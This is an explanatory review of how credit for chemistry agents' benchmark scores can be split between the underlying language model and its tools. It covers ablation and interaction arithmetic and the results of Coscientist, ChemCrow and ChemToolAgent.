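# Whether chemistry agents owe their capability to external tools or to the underlying language model

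## How can a score be divided between a model and its tools?

A chemistry agent is a language model connected to tools such as chemical software, databases or laboratory equipment. The model reads a problem, uses the tools for calculations or data, and writes an answer or sends instructions to a machine. Coscientist and ChemCrow were the first well-known examples. When such a system plans a synthesis correctly, both the model and the tools have contributed. If most of the capability comes from the tools, a mediocre model with good tools is already capable, but if most of it comes from the model, capability will rise with each new generation of models, whatever tools people attach.

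### The model and the loop

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads a passage as a sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of words or symbols, and produces one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) describes the usual stages of training. The model is first pretrained on a vast body of unlabelled text, then fine-tuned on worked examples so that it follows instructions, and then adjusted further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good complete answers. A reasoning model has also been trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The model's parameters stay fixed after training, so anything it can use about a compound comes either from those parameters or from the text in front of it, called the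 context.

To use a tool, the model writes a command between special markers. A program outside the model detects the markers, runs the command and appends the result to the context, and the model continues writing from the longer text. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) sets out this procedure formally. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave the loop its common form of thought, action and observation. A thought is text that changes only the context, an action is a command sent to something outside the model, and an observation is the result that comes back.

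Suppose a chemist asks how much aspirin to weigh out for 250 millilitres of a 0.010 mole-per-litre solution. The context starts with the question and a list of available tools. In its first thought, the model writes that it needs the molar mass, the mass of one mole of the compound. It looks up "aspirin" with a name-lookup tool, which returns the structure as a line of text, CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. It passes that line to a mass calculator, which adds up the masses of nine carbon, eight hydrogen and four oxygen atoms and returns 180.16 grams per mole. In a second thought, the model converts millilitres to litres and sets up the product 0.250 × 0.010 × 180.16. A calculator returns 0.4504, and the model answers 0.450 grams.

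Credit is hard to assign even in this example. The tools supplied the structure and the arithmetic, while the model chose the formula and converted the units. A strong model might also recall aspirin's molar mass and do the multiplication itself, and then removing all three tools would not change the answer.

The scaffold, the prompts and code that run the loop, can change a score even when the model and tools stay the same. A fair comparison therefore keeps the scaffold constant. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of graded tasks for chemistry agents, runs every model in the same loop with one tool call per step. Each task allows between 10 and 100 calls, after which the model can only submit an answer.

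### Molecules as text, and synthesis in reverse

The line of text in the aspirin example is written in SMILES, the Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System, which dates from 1988. Letters stand for atoms, and most hydrogens are left out. An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and lower-case letters mark atoms in aromatic rings such as benzene. A repeated digit marks two atoms that bond to close a ring. One molecule can have many valid SMILES, so software converts them to a single canonical form, which databases such as PubChem and ChEMBL use as an identifier. Chawla, González-Montiel and colleagues (2026), in *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, point out that the notation's main weakness is that molecules are not one-dimensional, and atoms that share a bond may be far apart in the string. In aspirin's SMILES, the two ring carbons labelled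 1 are bonded to each other, although four other carbons separate them in the string. Chemical software handles this easily, but a language model has to track the bond through a sequence of tokens, and one misplaced digit gives a different molecule or an impossible one.

Retrosynthesis means planning a synthesis backwards, from the target molecule to starting materials that a chemist can buy. Aspirin needs only one step, because cutting its ester bond leads back to salicylic acid and acetic anhydride, which are both sold commercially. Larger targets need several steps, with several possible cuts at each. If there were 20 plausible cuts at every step, there would be 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible five-step routes. To handle this many possibilities, planning software uses a trained predictor to suggest promising cuts, a search procedure to explore them and a catalogue to check whether a branch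 has reached something a chemist can buy.

### What tools supply

The tools that chemistry agents use fall into five groups according to what they supply. A retrosynthesis planner combines several kinds of help. The 75 tools that Liu and colleagues assembled for Crucible include examples from every group except physical action, which the benchmark replaces with simulated laboratory robots and published measurements.

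| What the tool supplies | Example | Could a model supply it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | RDKit, a library that reads SMILES and counts atoms or functional groups | Yes, though long calculations take a great deal of text |
| Stored measurements and records | Crystallography Open Database; lists of purchasable compounds | Only what its training text contained |
| Learned predictions | The cut-suggesting model inside the planner AiZynthFinder | Yes, given similar training data |
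| Physical simulation | PySCF for quantum chemistry; GROMACS for molecular motion | It can estimate the result, but rarely carry out the calculation |
| Physical action | A liquid-handling robot | No |

The last column draws heavily on the reasoning in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025), which examines what a text-only model could achieve by imitating its tools. Such a model can write out a calculation step by step, but the text gets longer as the problem grows. Solving a system of *n* linear equations takes a few tokens of code, whereas writing out the full elimination takes a number of steps proportional to *n*³. Any limit on length therefore makes some problems too large to write out, and quantum-chemical simulation reaches that limit almost at once. A model could still learn to predict a simulation's result, but the prediction would lack the simulation's guarantees.

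Missing information is harder for a model to overcome than a long calculation. In Lin and Xu's limiting case, a model without access to a random function can only guess its *m*-bit output, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. Chemical properties are more predictable because they follow trends in structure. A model can therefore estimate a boiling point that nobody has recorded, though confirming the estimate requires a measurement.

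*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) examines the question in theory for recurrent networks, which process a sequence while carrying a fixed amount of working memory. Such a network can reproduce internally any tool that has finite memory and a limited set of commands and replies. This takes at most ⌈log₂|M|⌉ extra bits of working memory plus a constant, where |M| is the number of states the tool's memory can take, so a tool with a million states needs about 20 bits. An unlimited external tape, however, adds computing power that the network lacked. The theorem has limits when applied to chemistry agents. It leaves out the parameters needed to hold the tool's contents, which are the main requirement for a database, and it shows that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it. Most current language models are also transformers,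 a different design.

A model cannot dispense a liquid without equipment, however much it is trained, but benchmarks often use a substitute for physical action. In Crucible's reaction-optimisation tasks, the agent picks conditions and the environment returns a yield that chemists had already measured and published. A model that had memorised the published data could in principle do the task without this lookup.

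### The four scores

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures the change in its score. Removing the tools from an agent is the obvious ablation here, but by itself it reveals nothing about what a better model would have added. That takes a weaker and a stronger model, each tested with and without tools on the same tasks. Write W₀ and W₁ for the weaker model's scores without and with tools, and S₀ and S₁ for the stronger model's. Then:

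- tool gain: T(W) = W₁ − W₀ for the weaker model, and T(S) = S₁ − S₀ for the stronger
- model gain: M(0) = S₀ − W₀ without tools, and M(1) = S₁ − W₁ with them
- interaction: I = T(S) − T(W) = M(1) − M(0) = S₁ − S₀ − W₁ + W₀

The interaction is how much more the tools add to the stronger model than to the weaker one. If it is zero, the model gain and the tool gain each have a single value, and they add up to the total improvement, S₁ − W₀. Otherwise, that total can be split in two equally correct ways, M(0) + T(S) or T(W) + M(1).

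In an invented example, a weaker model scores 20 without tools (W₀) and 30 with them (W₁), while a stronger model scores 40 without tools (S₀) and 80 with them (S₁). Upgrading the model and adding tools together raise the score by 60 points. If the model upgrade comes first, it adds 20 points and the tools add 40. If the tools come first, they add 10 points and the upgrade adds 50. The tools therefore account for two-thirds of the improvement in the first case and one-sixth in the second, because the gain from whichever change comes second includes the 30-point interaction. Removing each part in turn from the finished system doesn't solve the problem, because losing the tools lowers the score by 40 points and losing the stronger model lowers it by 50, which adds up to 90 points of credit for a 60-point improvement.

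The interaction can also be negative, which suggests that the tools and the model are partly substitutes. Suppose the weaker model scores 20 without tools and 70 with them, while the stronger model scores 60 without tools and 80 with them. The tools add 50 points to the weaker model but only 20 to the stronger one, because the stronger model can already do much of what they offer. Whichever improvement is counted first, the tools or the stronger model, gets the larger share of the total 60-point gain. A positive interaction suggests instead that using the tools well takes skill.

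Geneticists met the same difficulty in arguments over nature and nurture. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin adds that any division of credit between causes depends on the cases sampled. The same holds for agents. A comparison of two nearly equal models will show a small gain from the model even where the model matters enormously, and a benchmark full of arithmetic will overstate the general value of calculators.

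One response is to average each part's contribution over every possible order of assembly. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from cooperative game theory. In the first invented example, it gives the tools 25 points and the model 35. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) applies it to the modules of an agent, and *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) applies it to five scaffold components, including tool use, which requires testing all 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The average is a convention, though, and doesn't settle practical questions. Finding out what happens when a strong model loses its tools requires T(S), and finding out what a better model would add to an existing toolkit requires M(1).

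The interaction between model and tools also depends on whether gains are measured in points or as ratios. If tools raise one model's score from 10 to 20 and another's from 30 to 60, both scores double, so there is no interaction as a ratio, but the second model gains 20 more points than the first. Epidemiologists face the same choice when two exposures act together. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guideline, presents a layout that shows the separate and joint effects side by side, so that readers can calculate the interaction either way. Publishing all four scores, for each model with and without tools, lets readers do the same for agents.

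Tools can also do damage even when they raise the overall score. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the tool gain into failures that the tools repair and successes that they spoil. The paper studies image models, but its accounting applies to any agent. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks alone, and tools repair 20 of the failures but spoil 10 of the successes, the gain is 10 points. A second toolkit that repairs 10 failures and spoils no successes has the same gain and is much safer to use. The gain also has a ceiling, because tools can repair at most five tasks if the model already solves 95 of the 100.

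### What can distort the comparison

Some scaffolds force the model to use tools, for example by requiring a tool call before every answer, including answers the model would have got right alone. That lowers the score with tools. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that even their alternating format, a milder constraint, leaves the model less freedom in how it reasons. Lin and Xu's proof that tools only widen what a model can do assumes that the model may ignore them. For the run without tools, Ma and colleagues give the model no tools at all, and they count separately the answers that change when tools are available but the model calls none. Leaving the tool descriptions in the prompt and forbidding tool use would mix that effect into the baseline. The baseline also depends on whether "without tools" means without chemistry software or without Python as well, since a few lines of Python can replace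 a molar-mass calculator.

Other tasks have no meaningful score without a tool. Crucible's optimisation tasks give zero for conditions the agent has not tested, and its molecular-dynamics tasks check output files that only a simulation would produce. W₀ and S₀ are therefore both zero by construction, so the model gain without tools is also zero, even if the stronger model has much more chemical knowledge. Including such tasks in an average inflates the tool gain.

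Training a model to use tools can make the tools' measured contribution look larger or smaller than it is. *Toolformer* (2023) introduced a model that taught itself when and how to call calculators, search engines and calendars, and developers now commonly train models on tool use. A model with that training may gain more from tools than an equally knowledgeable one without it, even though the extra skill is in the model's parameters. *ToLeaP* (2025) warns that training a model to write tool calls can damage its general command of language, which would lower its score without tools and make the tools look more valuable. Conversely, *Tool-to-Self* (2026) suggests that a model may absorb part of a tool's contribution while training with it, and *SpatialCLI* (2026) tries to produce that effect deliberately. The measured gain from the tool then shrinks, even though the ability came from the tool.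 Both papers concern vision and spatial tasks, but the mechanism is not specific to images.

The remaining problem is grading. Human readers and language models used as judges may reward fluent, well-organised answers, and a model without tools can write fluently about a molecule whose structure it has got wrong. A judge that rewards fluency therefore understates the gain from tools. For this reason, Liu and colleagues avoid language-model judges and use fixed programs that check each submission against chemical criteria. Fixed checks can be too narrow, however. In Crucible's retrosynthesis tasks, routes get credit only if they are identical to the one in the original patent, so a different route that would work in the laboratory scores zero. This gives a planner trained on patents an advantage over a model that reasons its way to an alternative.

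## What did the first chemistry agents, Coscientist and ChemCrow, show?

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. By the end of April, a team at Carnegie Mellon University had posted a preprint on Coscientist, a chemistry agent that ran on GPT-4, and a team from the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Rochester had posted one on ChemCrow, which also ran on it. Journal versions followed in December 2023 and May 2024. GPT-4 is now several model generations old, so its scores don't show what current models can do. The comparisons are still useful because both teams tested GPT-4 with and without tools on some tasks. Neither team reported all four scores, and the missing ones differ between the two.

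### Coscientist's Planner and its four commands

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, built their system around a GPT-4 module called the Planner. It works through requests such as "perform multiple Suzuki reactions" using four commands. GOOGLE passes a question to a web-search module. PYTHON runs code in an isolated container, mostly to calculate quantities. DOCUMENTATION retrieves passages from equipment manuals, and EXPERIMENT sends code to a laboratory robot or writes out a procedure for a person to follow. Each command's output goes back into the Planner's context.

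None of Coscientist's four commands calls a reaction predictor or a retrosynthesis planner, so its chemical knowledge came mainly from web pages and GPT-4's own parameters. The web-search module is also a language model, which turns the Planner's question into search queries, reads the pages and writes a summary. Using a better model in this module would improve the tool, which makes the contributions of model and tool harder to separate.

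*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, a 2023 preprint by Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, includes the log of a run in which they asked for a synthesis of aspirin. The Planner searched the web and found the standard reaction of salicylic acid with acetic anhydride. It then wrote a short program to calculate the quantities for 100 milligrams of product, entering the three molar masses without looking them up. Python returned 76.67 milligrams of salicylic acid and 56.67 of acetic anhydride. The web supplied the reaction and its balanced equation, the model supplied the molar masses and set up the calculation, and Python did the arithmetic.

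A run on the sweetener aspartame went less well. The search result described aspartame as a methyl ester of two linked amino acids, but the Planner calculated quantities for the amino acids alone and left out the methyl group. The search tool had supplied the necessary fact, but GPT-4 didn't use it.

### Seven syntheses with and without web search

For the journal version, Boiko and colleagues tested the web-search module on seven common compounds: acetaminophen (paracetamol), aspirin, nitroaniline, phenolphthalein, ibuprofen, ethyl acetate and benzoic acid. They asked each system for a detailed synthesis and graded the answer from 1 to 5. A 5 meant a very detailed and chemically accurate procedure, a 4 meant one without quantities, and a 3 meant correct chemistry without step-by-step instructions. Anything below 3 counted as a failure. The team acknowledged that another grader might have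 scored some answers differently.

Of the four models run without search, GPT-4 did best, and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 came close. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's earlier model, did much worse, and Falcon-40B, then one of the leading open-weight models, failed on most compounds. All four got ibuprofen wrong. Most also got nitroaniline wrong because they chose the obvious approach, adding a nitro group directly to aniline, which gives a mixture with very little of the wanted product. Only GPT-4 sometimes avoided that mistake.

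With web search, GPT-4 scored 5 in every trial on acetaminophen, aspirin, nitroaniline and phenolphthalein. It was also the only system to reach the passing score of 3 on ibuprofen. But it scored below some of the other models on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid. Boiko and colleagues suggest that search added little for these compounds because they are so widely discussed. In its plain-language account, Carnegie Mellon University credits the search-enabled GPT-4 with "some of the highest scores", which fits these mixed results.

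GPT-3.5 with the same search module trailed GPT-4 with search, mainly because it didn't follow the instructions on output format. Access to the same web pages was therefore not enough to make the two models equal. But formatting errors are a poor measure of chemical ability, and a scaffold that repaired them might have narrowed the gap.

In the preprint, Boiko and colleagues had been more positive about GPT-3.5. They recommended it for the web-search module because it ran much faster than GPT-4 "with no appreciable loss of quality". The two judgements may concern different jobs. A GPT-4 Planner can use search results even if they are poorly organised, whereas the seven-compound test graded the searcher's output directly. If that is the explanation, an agent with a strong central model can still work well with a weaker model inside its tools.

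This small test comes closer than anything else in the two papers to the full four-score design, because it includes a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without search. But it covers only one tool and seven compounds, all with published syntheses. It measures how well a model finds and reports a known procedure, not how well it plans a route to a molecule that nobody has made.

### Using equipment newer than the model

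GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. To test the agent on something the model could not have learned, Boiko and colleagues asked it to use a heater-shaker, a module released after that date for the Opentrons OT-2 liquid-handling robot. They split the robot's programming manual into sections and used an OpenAI model to convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When the Planner sends a query, the system embeds the query too, finds the sections with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the context.

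The task was to carry out two palladium-catalysed reactions, a Suzuki and a Sonogashira coupling, each of which joins two carbon fragments. The robot had a plate of stock solutions that included several possible starting materials, two catalysts and two bases. The Planner looked up typical conditions, chose reagents, calculated volumes and wrote the robot's program. The first version used a method name for the heater-shaker that didn't exist, but the program ran after the Planner consulted the manual and corrected the name. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. Chemical analysis found the expected product in both mixtures.

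The failed first attempt served as an accidental ablation. With the same model, task and robot, the program failed before the Planner read the manual and ran afterwards. The manual supplied missing information that the model could not have worked out by reasoning, though any model trained on a later copy of the manual might already know the method name. Coscientist also chose reagents well. Across repeated runs, it never picked a chemically wrong partner, such as phenylboronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction. That success could have come from the web, where about half the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia, or from GPT-4's training. The team did not run the reactions without web search, so the experiment cannot separate the two.

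In a harder test, the agent had to use a programming language that GPT-4 did not know, from Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments remotely. Given the documentation, the agent picked suitable functions in every case the team tried. Its code for analysing a caffeine sample ran successfully at the company's laboratory, but the machine injected an air bubble along with the sample.

The model also had to do some of the reasoning when it used instruments. In one exercise, Coscientist had to use measurements of absorbed light to work out which wells of a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid. It took the measurements and wrote code to analyse them, but reached the right answer only after it was prompted to think through how different colours absorb light.

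### The yield-optimisation game

In another experiment, Boiko and colleagues took away the chemistry tools and had the model search for the reaction conditions with the highest yield. They used two published datasets in which chemists had measured every combination of the available conditions. One covered a Suzuki reaction with different ligands, bases and solvents, and the other a Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which joins carbon to nitrogen. The model proposed a combination, received the recorded yield, commented on the result and tried again, for up to 20 rounds, enough to cover 5.2 per cent of the possible combinations in the Suzuki set and 6.9 per cent in the other. The recorded yields replaced new laboratory experiments, and the model had to choose each combination without guidance from the dataset.

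The team scored each round by its normalised advantage. If *y* is the yield in that round, *ȳ* the average yield over all combinations and *y*ₘₐₓ the best one, then

normalised advantage = (*y* − *ȳ*) / (*y*ₘₐₓ − *ȳ*).

Suppose the average yield is 40 per cent and the best is 90. A round that gives 65 per cent scores 0.5, the best conditions score 1, and a below-average yield scores less than zero. The team also tracked the highest score so far, which can never fall. Luck alone improves this second measure, since the best of 20 random picks will, on average, beat about 95 per cent of all combinations. A rise in the round-by-round score is therefore better evidence that the model is learning from its results.

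GPT-4's scores rose from round to round. On the Suzuki data, GPT-4 was tested with and without ten randomly chosen yields in the prompt. The extra data prevented poor opening guesses, but both versions ended at the same best score. On the Buchwald–Hartwig data, GPT-4 did about equally well whether it saw compounds as names or as SMILES. GPT-3.5 produced very few usable rounds, mainly because it could not keep to JSON, the structured text format that the game required, so its result is almost no guide to how well it would have chosen conditions.

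The game also included Bayesian optimisation, a standard software tool for the same job, which fits a statistical model to the yields seen so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. GPT-4, working without this tool, beat it on both measures, although the team cautioned that the round-by-round comparison may be unfair to a method that deliberately spends rounds exploring. The result adds a fifth score to the usual four, for a specialised tool with no language model.

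The main alternative explanation is that GPT-4 remembered the data. Both datasets were public, and Boiko and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4 had seen them in training. They argue that a model that had memorised the yields would have made better first guesses. That argument counts against word-for-word recall, but general knowledge of which ligands and bases tend to work would still help, and that knowledge comes from the underlying model. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025) later credited pretraining with this kind of advantage. Looking up yields in a table is also an easier test than running reactions in a laboratory. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues have since compared language models with chemists on real reactions in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*.

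### ChemCrow's specialised tools

ChemCrow, described in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), gave GPT-4 far more chemical help by connecting it to 18 tools through a loop of thought, action and observation. Some look up information, such as the SMILES string for a chemical name, a compound's price or whether it is patented. Some calculate molecular weights, compare structures or list functional groups. Others search the web and the literature or run Python. The most powerful tools come from IBM's RXN4Chemistry service, whose neural networks, trained on chemical reactions, predict products and plan multistep syntheses. Another tool sends the resulting procedure to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic laboratory.

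As in Coscientist, several of ChemCrow's tools contain language models. The literature search uses one to summarise passages, and the robot tool uses one to repair procedures. Removing the tools therefore also removes some language-model work.

Through RoboRXN, ChemCrow made the insect repellent DEET and three known thiourea organocatalysts, small organic molecules that speed up reactions. For one of these catalysts, the user asked only for a thiourea that accelerates a particular reaction, so the agent had to find a suitable molecule before planning how to make it. All four syntheses gave the intended compound. But Bran and colleagues write that a person with access to the same tools could have used them one by one "with likely the same result".

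That concession leaves the model as the operator of the tools. The IBM planner supplied the route and the robot carried it out, while GPT-4 decided which tool to call, passed results between tools and handled errors. RoboRXN often rejects a predicted procedure, for instance because it specifies too little solvent, and a person normally has to correct it. ChemCrow read the error messages and revised the procedure until the platform accepted it. The team did not count how often this succeeded or compare it with a fixed program that makes the same repairs, so the benefit of using GPT-4 for this task remains unmeasured.

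Another demonstration relied more on Python than on chemical software. At a user's request, ChemCrow cleaned a dataset of coloured compounds, trained a statistical model on it and proposed a molecule that should absorb light most strongly at 369 nanometres. Chemists made the compound, which turned out to be new, and measured its peak at 336 nanometres. Again there was no run without the tools, and none with another language model.

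### Expert graders and a GPT-4 grader

The main comparison in the ChemCrow paper covers 14 tasks in synthesis, molecular design and chemical reasoning. Bran and colleagues gave each one to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 alone, which they told to act as an expert chemist. Four expert chemists then rated the answers for chemical correctness, quality of reasoning and completeness, and chose the one they preferred.

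Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) report in their *ChemCrow* preprint that they tried to hide which system had written each answer. They shuffled the answers and had a language model rewrite ChemCrow's output as an ordinary reply, so that its format wouldn't identify it. They also drew every molecule that an answer mentioned. This took a good deal of interpretation for GPT-4's answers, because the names it gave often didn't match the reactions it described.

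The experts preferred ChemCrow overall, and its lead was largest on the harder tasks. ChemCrow scored higher on correctness and completeness, but the two systems scored about the same on quality of reasoning. Bran and colleagues expected that similarity, since GPT-4 does the reasoning in both. Their conclusion lists reasoning among ChemCrow's advantages, which seems to conflict with their results. If the ratings are right, the tools mostly gave GPT-4 better facts to reason with.

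For Takemoto's catalyst, one of the three that the robot made, ChemCrow proposed a single step from two simpler compounds, with conditions and quantities. GPT-4 alone proposed a long sequence that added and removed protecting groups for no reason and never reached the target. But a second copy of GPT-4, used as an automatic grader, gave the flawed plan the higher mark and praised its "deep understanding of organic synthesis". Over all 14 tasks, this grader favoured GPT-4 without tools, generally because its answers were fluent and looked complete. GPT-4 failed to recognise wrong solutions to problems it could not solve. Anyone relying on the automatic grades would have concluded that the tools made GPT-4 worse.

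Experts rated GPT-4 alone above ChemCrow on some easy tasks. The syntheses of DEET and paracetamol are well known, so GPT-4 could give a fuller answer from memory. This resembles Coscientist's results on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, but the two studies differ on paracetamol. GPT-4 with web search got full marks for it in every Coscientist trial, whereas ChemCrow lost to GPT-4 alone. A web page on paracetamol may contain a complete written procedure, while a synthesis planner returns only a sequence of operations. How much tools help with a given molecule depends on the tool and the grading scheme as well as the model.

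ChemCrow's instructions may also have contributed to these losses. In every experiment, the team told it to favour tools over its own knowledge, to demonstrate the tools' benefits. An agent free to answer from memory might have matched GPT-4 on the easy tasks and kept its lead on the hard ones, so the results probably understate what GPT-4 with optional tools could have done. They also provide little evidence about whether GPT-4 could judge for itself when it needed tools.

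The design also favoured ChemCrow in other ways. The team worked with chemists to write tasks that would test the use of chemical tools, and acknowledged that this selection could introduce bias. GPT-4 alone also lacked ChemCrow's loop and detailed instructions, so part of the measured difference may come from that scaffold. Each measure has 56 ratings, four for each of 14 tasks, and 14 tasks are a small sample of chemistry even if the graders agree closely. The preprint gives no scores for one task, a request for a molecule similar to nitroglycerin, because ChemCrow's safety check stopped the run.

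An early version of the preprint gives a rough idea of the gap between ChemCrow and GPT-4 alone. ChemCrow, with 13 tools, averaged 9.25 out of 10 for correctness and 9.62 for completing the task, while GPT-4 averaged 4.79 and 6.87. However, the developers did that grading themselves and called for an impartial team of chemists to repeat it. The four-expert panel was an improvement on this, and it also favored ChemCrow on correctness and completeness.

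### The missing scores

The table sets out which of the four scores each experiment supplies, with GPT-3.5 as the weaker model and GPT-4 as the stronger.

| Experiment | Weaker, no tools (W₀) | Weaker, with tools (W₁) | Stronger, no tools (S₀) | Stronger, with tools (S₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist: seven syntheses | Yes | Yes, web search only | Yes | Yes, web search only |
| Coscientist: yield game | Barely, owing to format errors | No | Yes | No |
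| Coscientist: robotic couplings | No | No | No | Yes |
| ChemCrow: 14 graded tasks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChemCrow: robotic syntheses | No | No | No | Yes |

ChemCrow's graded tasks therefore measure how much GPT-4 gained from tools, but not how much the agent would gain from a better model. They cannot show whether a weaker model with the same 18 tools would have done nearly as well, or whether a stronger one would have needed fewer of them. Coscientist's yield game did compare models, but GPT-3.5's formatting errors spoiled the comparison, and no run let GPT-4 call an optimiser. The most impressive demonstrations, in which robots made real compounds, supply only one score each. They show that the complete systems worked, but not how much the model and the tools each contributed.

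The studies also reveal little about how much individual tools contributed. The main text of the Coscientist paper reports no run of the complete agent with one command removed, and the appendices to the ChemCrow preprint contain no run with one tool removed. ChemCrow's advantage could have come almost entirely from IBM's synthesis planner, or from the converter that turns names into correct structures. Both explanations are plausible because most of GPT-4's errors in the early preprint were wrong names, wrong SMILES or wrongly predicted reactions. Outside groups could not easily run such tests on Coscientist because its developers withheld the full code on safety grounds. ChemCrow was easier to rerun, and *ChemToolAgent* (2024) later did so with newer models.

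### How the developers explained the results

Both teams credited the combination of model and tools. Boiko and colleagues write that Coscientist's capabilities "emerge when LLMs gain access to relevant research tools", and they read the synthesis test as evidence that models need outside sources to avoid inventing facts. Yet they also present GPT-4's play in the yield game, where it had no such sources, as evidence of chemical reasoning. Bran and colleagues divide the work more sharply, with GPT-4 doing the reasoning and the tools supplying expert knowledge. They say this arrangement turns GPT-4 from a confident but usually wrong source of information into a system that checks before it answers.

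In the preprint, Bran and colleagues write that ChemCrow cannot be expected to outperform the retrosynthesis software it relies on, and that tools cannot fully correct a model's faulty reasoning. A task they ran five times gives some direct evidence for the second point. ChemCrow had to predict what happens when 4-chlorophenylacetylene, a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond, reacts over two palladium catalysts. The milder catalyst should leave a double bond and the stronger one a single bond. The prediction tool returned the correct products every time, but in two of the five runs GPT-4 misread the SMILES of the second product, described a double bond that wasn't there, and based a false explanation on it. In all five answers, GPT-4 also called the first product a *cis*-alkene, a label that has no meaning for a double bond at the end of a chain.

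ChemCrow made a similar mistake when asked about the cost of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin. It found that the materials for making the drug would cost 91 dollars and that one milligram of the drug cost 6 dollars, and concluded that buying was cheaper. But the materials were enough to make far more than one milligram, and buying even 100 milligrams would cost 600 dollars. Bran and colleagues blamed a lack of suitable tools and proposed adding more, but ChemCrow already had the right prices and a working calculator. It needed to compare equal amounts. Another tool could have forced that comparison for this question, but a model with a better grasp of quantities would have made it unprompted.

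## On which chemistry tasks do tools help, and where do they hurt?

The tests of Coscientist and ChemCrow covered a few syntheses and 14 graded tasks. *ChemToolAgent*, a paper by a team at Ohio State University first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, made a much broader comparison. The team's agent, also called ChemToolAgent, runs the same loop of thought, action and observation as ChemCrow but has 29 tools instead of 18. The team built 16 of these tools from scratch and improved six of ChemCrow's, including some that had stopped working. It tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as underlying models with the new tools, with ChemCrow's tools and with no tools.

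The specialised tasks came from SMolInstruct, which covers 14 kinds of problem about molecules and reactions. The team used 50 examples of each kind. The general questions came from the chemistry parts of three exam-style benchmarks: 70 school and college questions from MMLU, 223 college-level calculations from SciBench and 93 graduate-level questions from GPQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the specialised tasks and all three sets of general questions.

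| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in ChemCrow | GPT-4o in ChemToolAgent | Claude alone | Claude in ChemCrow | Claude in ChemToolAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES to systematic name | 0 | 2 | 70 | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| Side effects of a drug | 44 | 36 | 70 | 62 | 32 | 68 |
| Reaction prediction | 12 | 72 | 78 | 22 | 70 | 80 |
| Retrosynthesis, one step | 0 | 8 | 42 | 0 | 22 | 42 |
| MMLU-Chemistry | 80.5 | 43.3 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 68.6 | 70.0 |
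| SciBench-Chemistry | 60.7 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| GPQA-Chemistry | 40.5 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 35.2 | 45.9 |

### Specialised tasks

Tools helped most on tasks where a good predictor already existed. With ChemToolAgent's tools, GPT-4o's score rose from 12% to 78% on predicting a reaction's product and from 0% to 42% on naming the reactants for one retrosynthetic step. On reaction prediction, Claude led GPT-4o by ten points without tools but by only two points with them, a difference of one question out of 50.

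Both models got these scores by calling IBM's reaction predictors. The best dedicated predictors, which involve no general-purpose language model, also score 78% and 42% on the same questions. GPT-4o had to recognise the task, choose the right tool and copy the molecule into it correctly, but it did not measurably improve the predictions. In converting SMILES into systematic names, the agent scored 70% and the dedicated model 54%, probably because the agent's tool can look names up in PubChem as well as predict them.

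GPT-4o's zero on retrosynthesis may understate its ability, because the grading accepts only the recorded reactants. IBM's predictors might also have seen some of the test reactions in training. The Ohio State team thinks this had little effect, because a version of the same predictor retrained on SMolInstruct's training examples scored about the same.

Tools hurt performance even on specialised tasks when the toolkit lacked the right one. ChemCrow has few tools for predicting molecular properties. On the yes-or-no question of whether compounds cross the blood–brain barrier, GPT-4o was right 70% of the time alone and 46% of the time in ChemCrow. Its typical error in predicting solubility rose from 1.3 to 4.4 log units, or from a factor of about 20 to more than 20,000. In ChemToolAgent, which has a predictor for each property, GPT-4o scored 90% on the blood–brain barrier task and its solubility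 error fell to 0.8 log units.

### Exam questions

On general questions, ChemToolAgent scored below its underlying model in five of six comparisons. With ChemToolAgent, GPT-4o's score fell from 80.5% to 71.0% on MMLU-Chemistry and from 40.5% to 33.8% on GPQA-Chemistry, and Claude's fell by between six and seven points on each. ChemCrow did even worse, and lowered GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Chemistry by 37 points.

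These tests are small, so a drop of 9.5 points on 70 questions is about seven questions. The team had also removed questions that every model answered correctly in a trial, which makes percentage differences look larger. Agreement between two models on two sets of questions is better evidence than any single figure. Literature search also did not help models on ChemBench, a collection of more than 2,700 chemistry questions.

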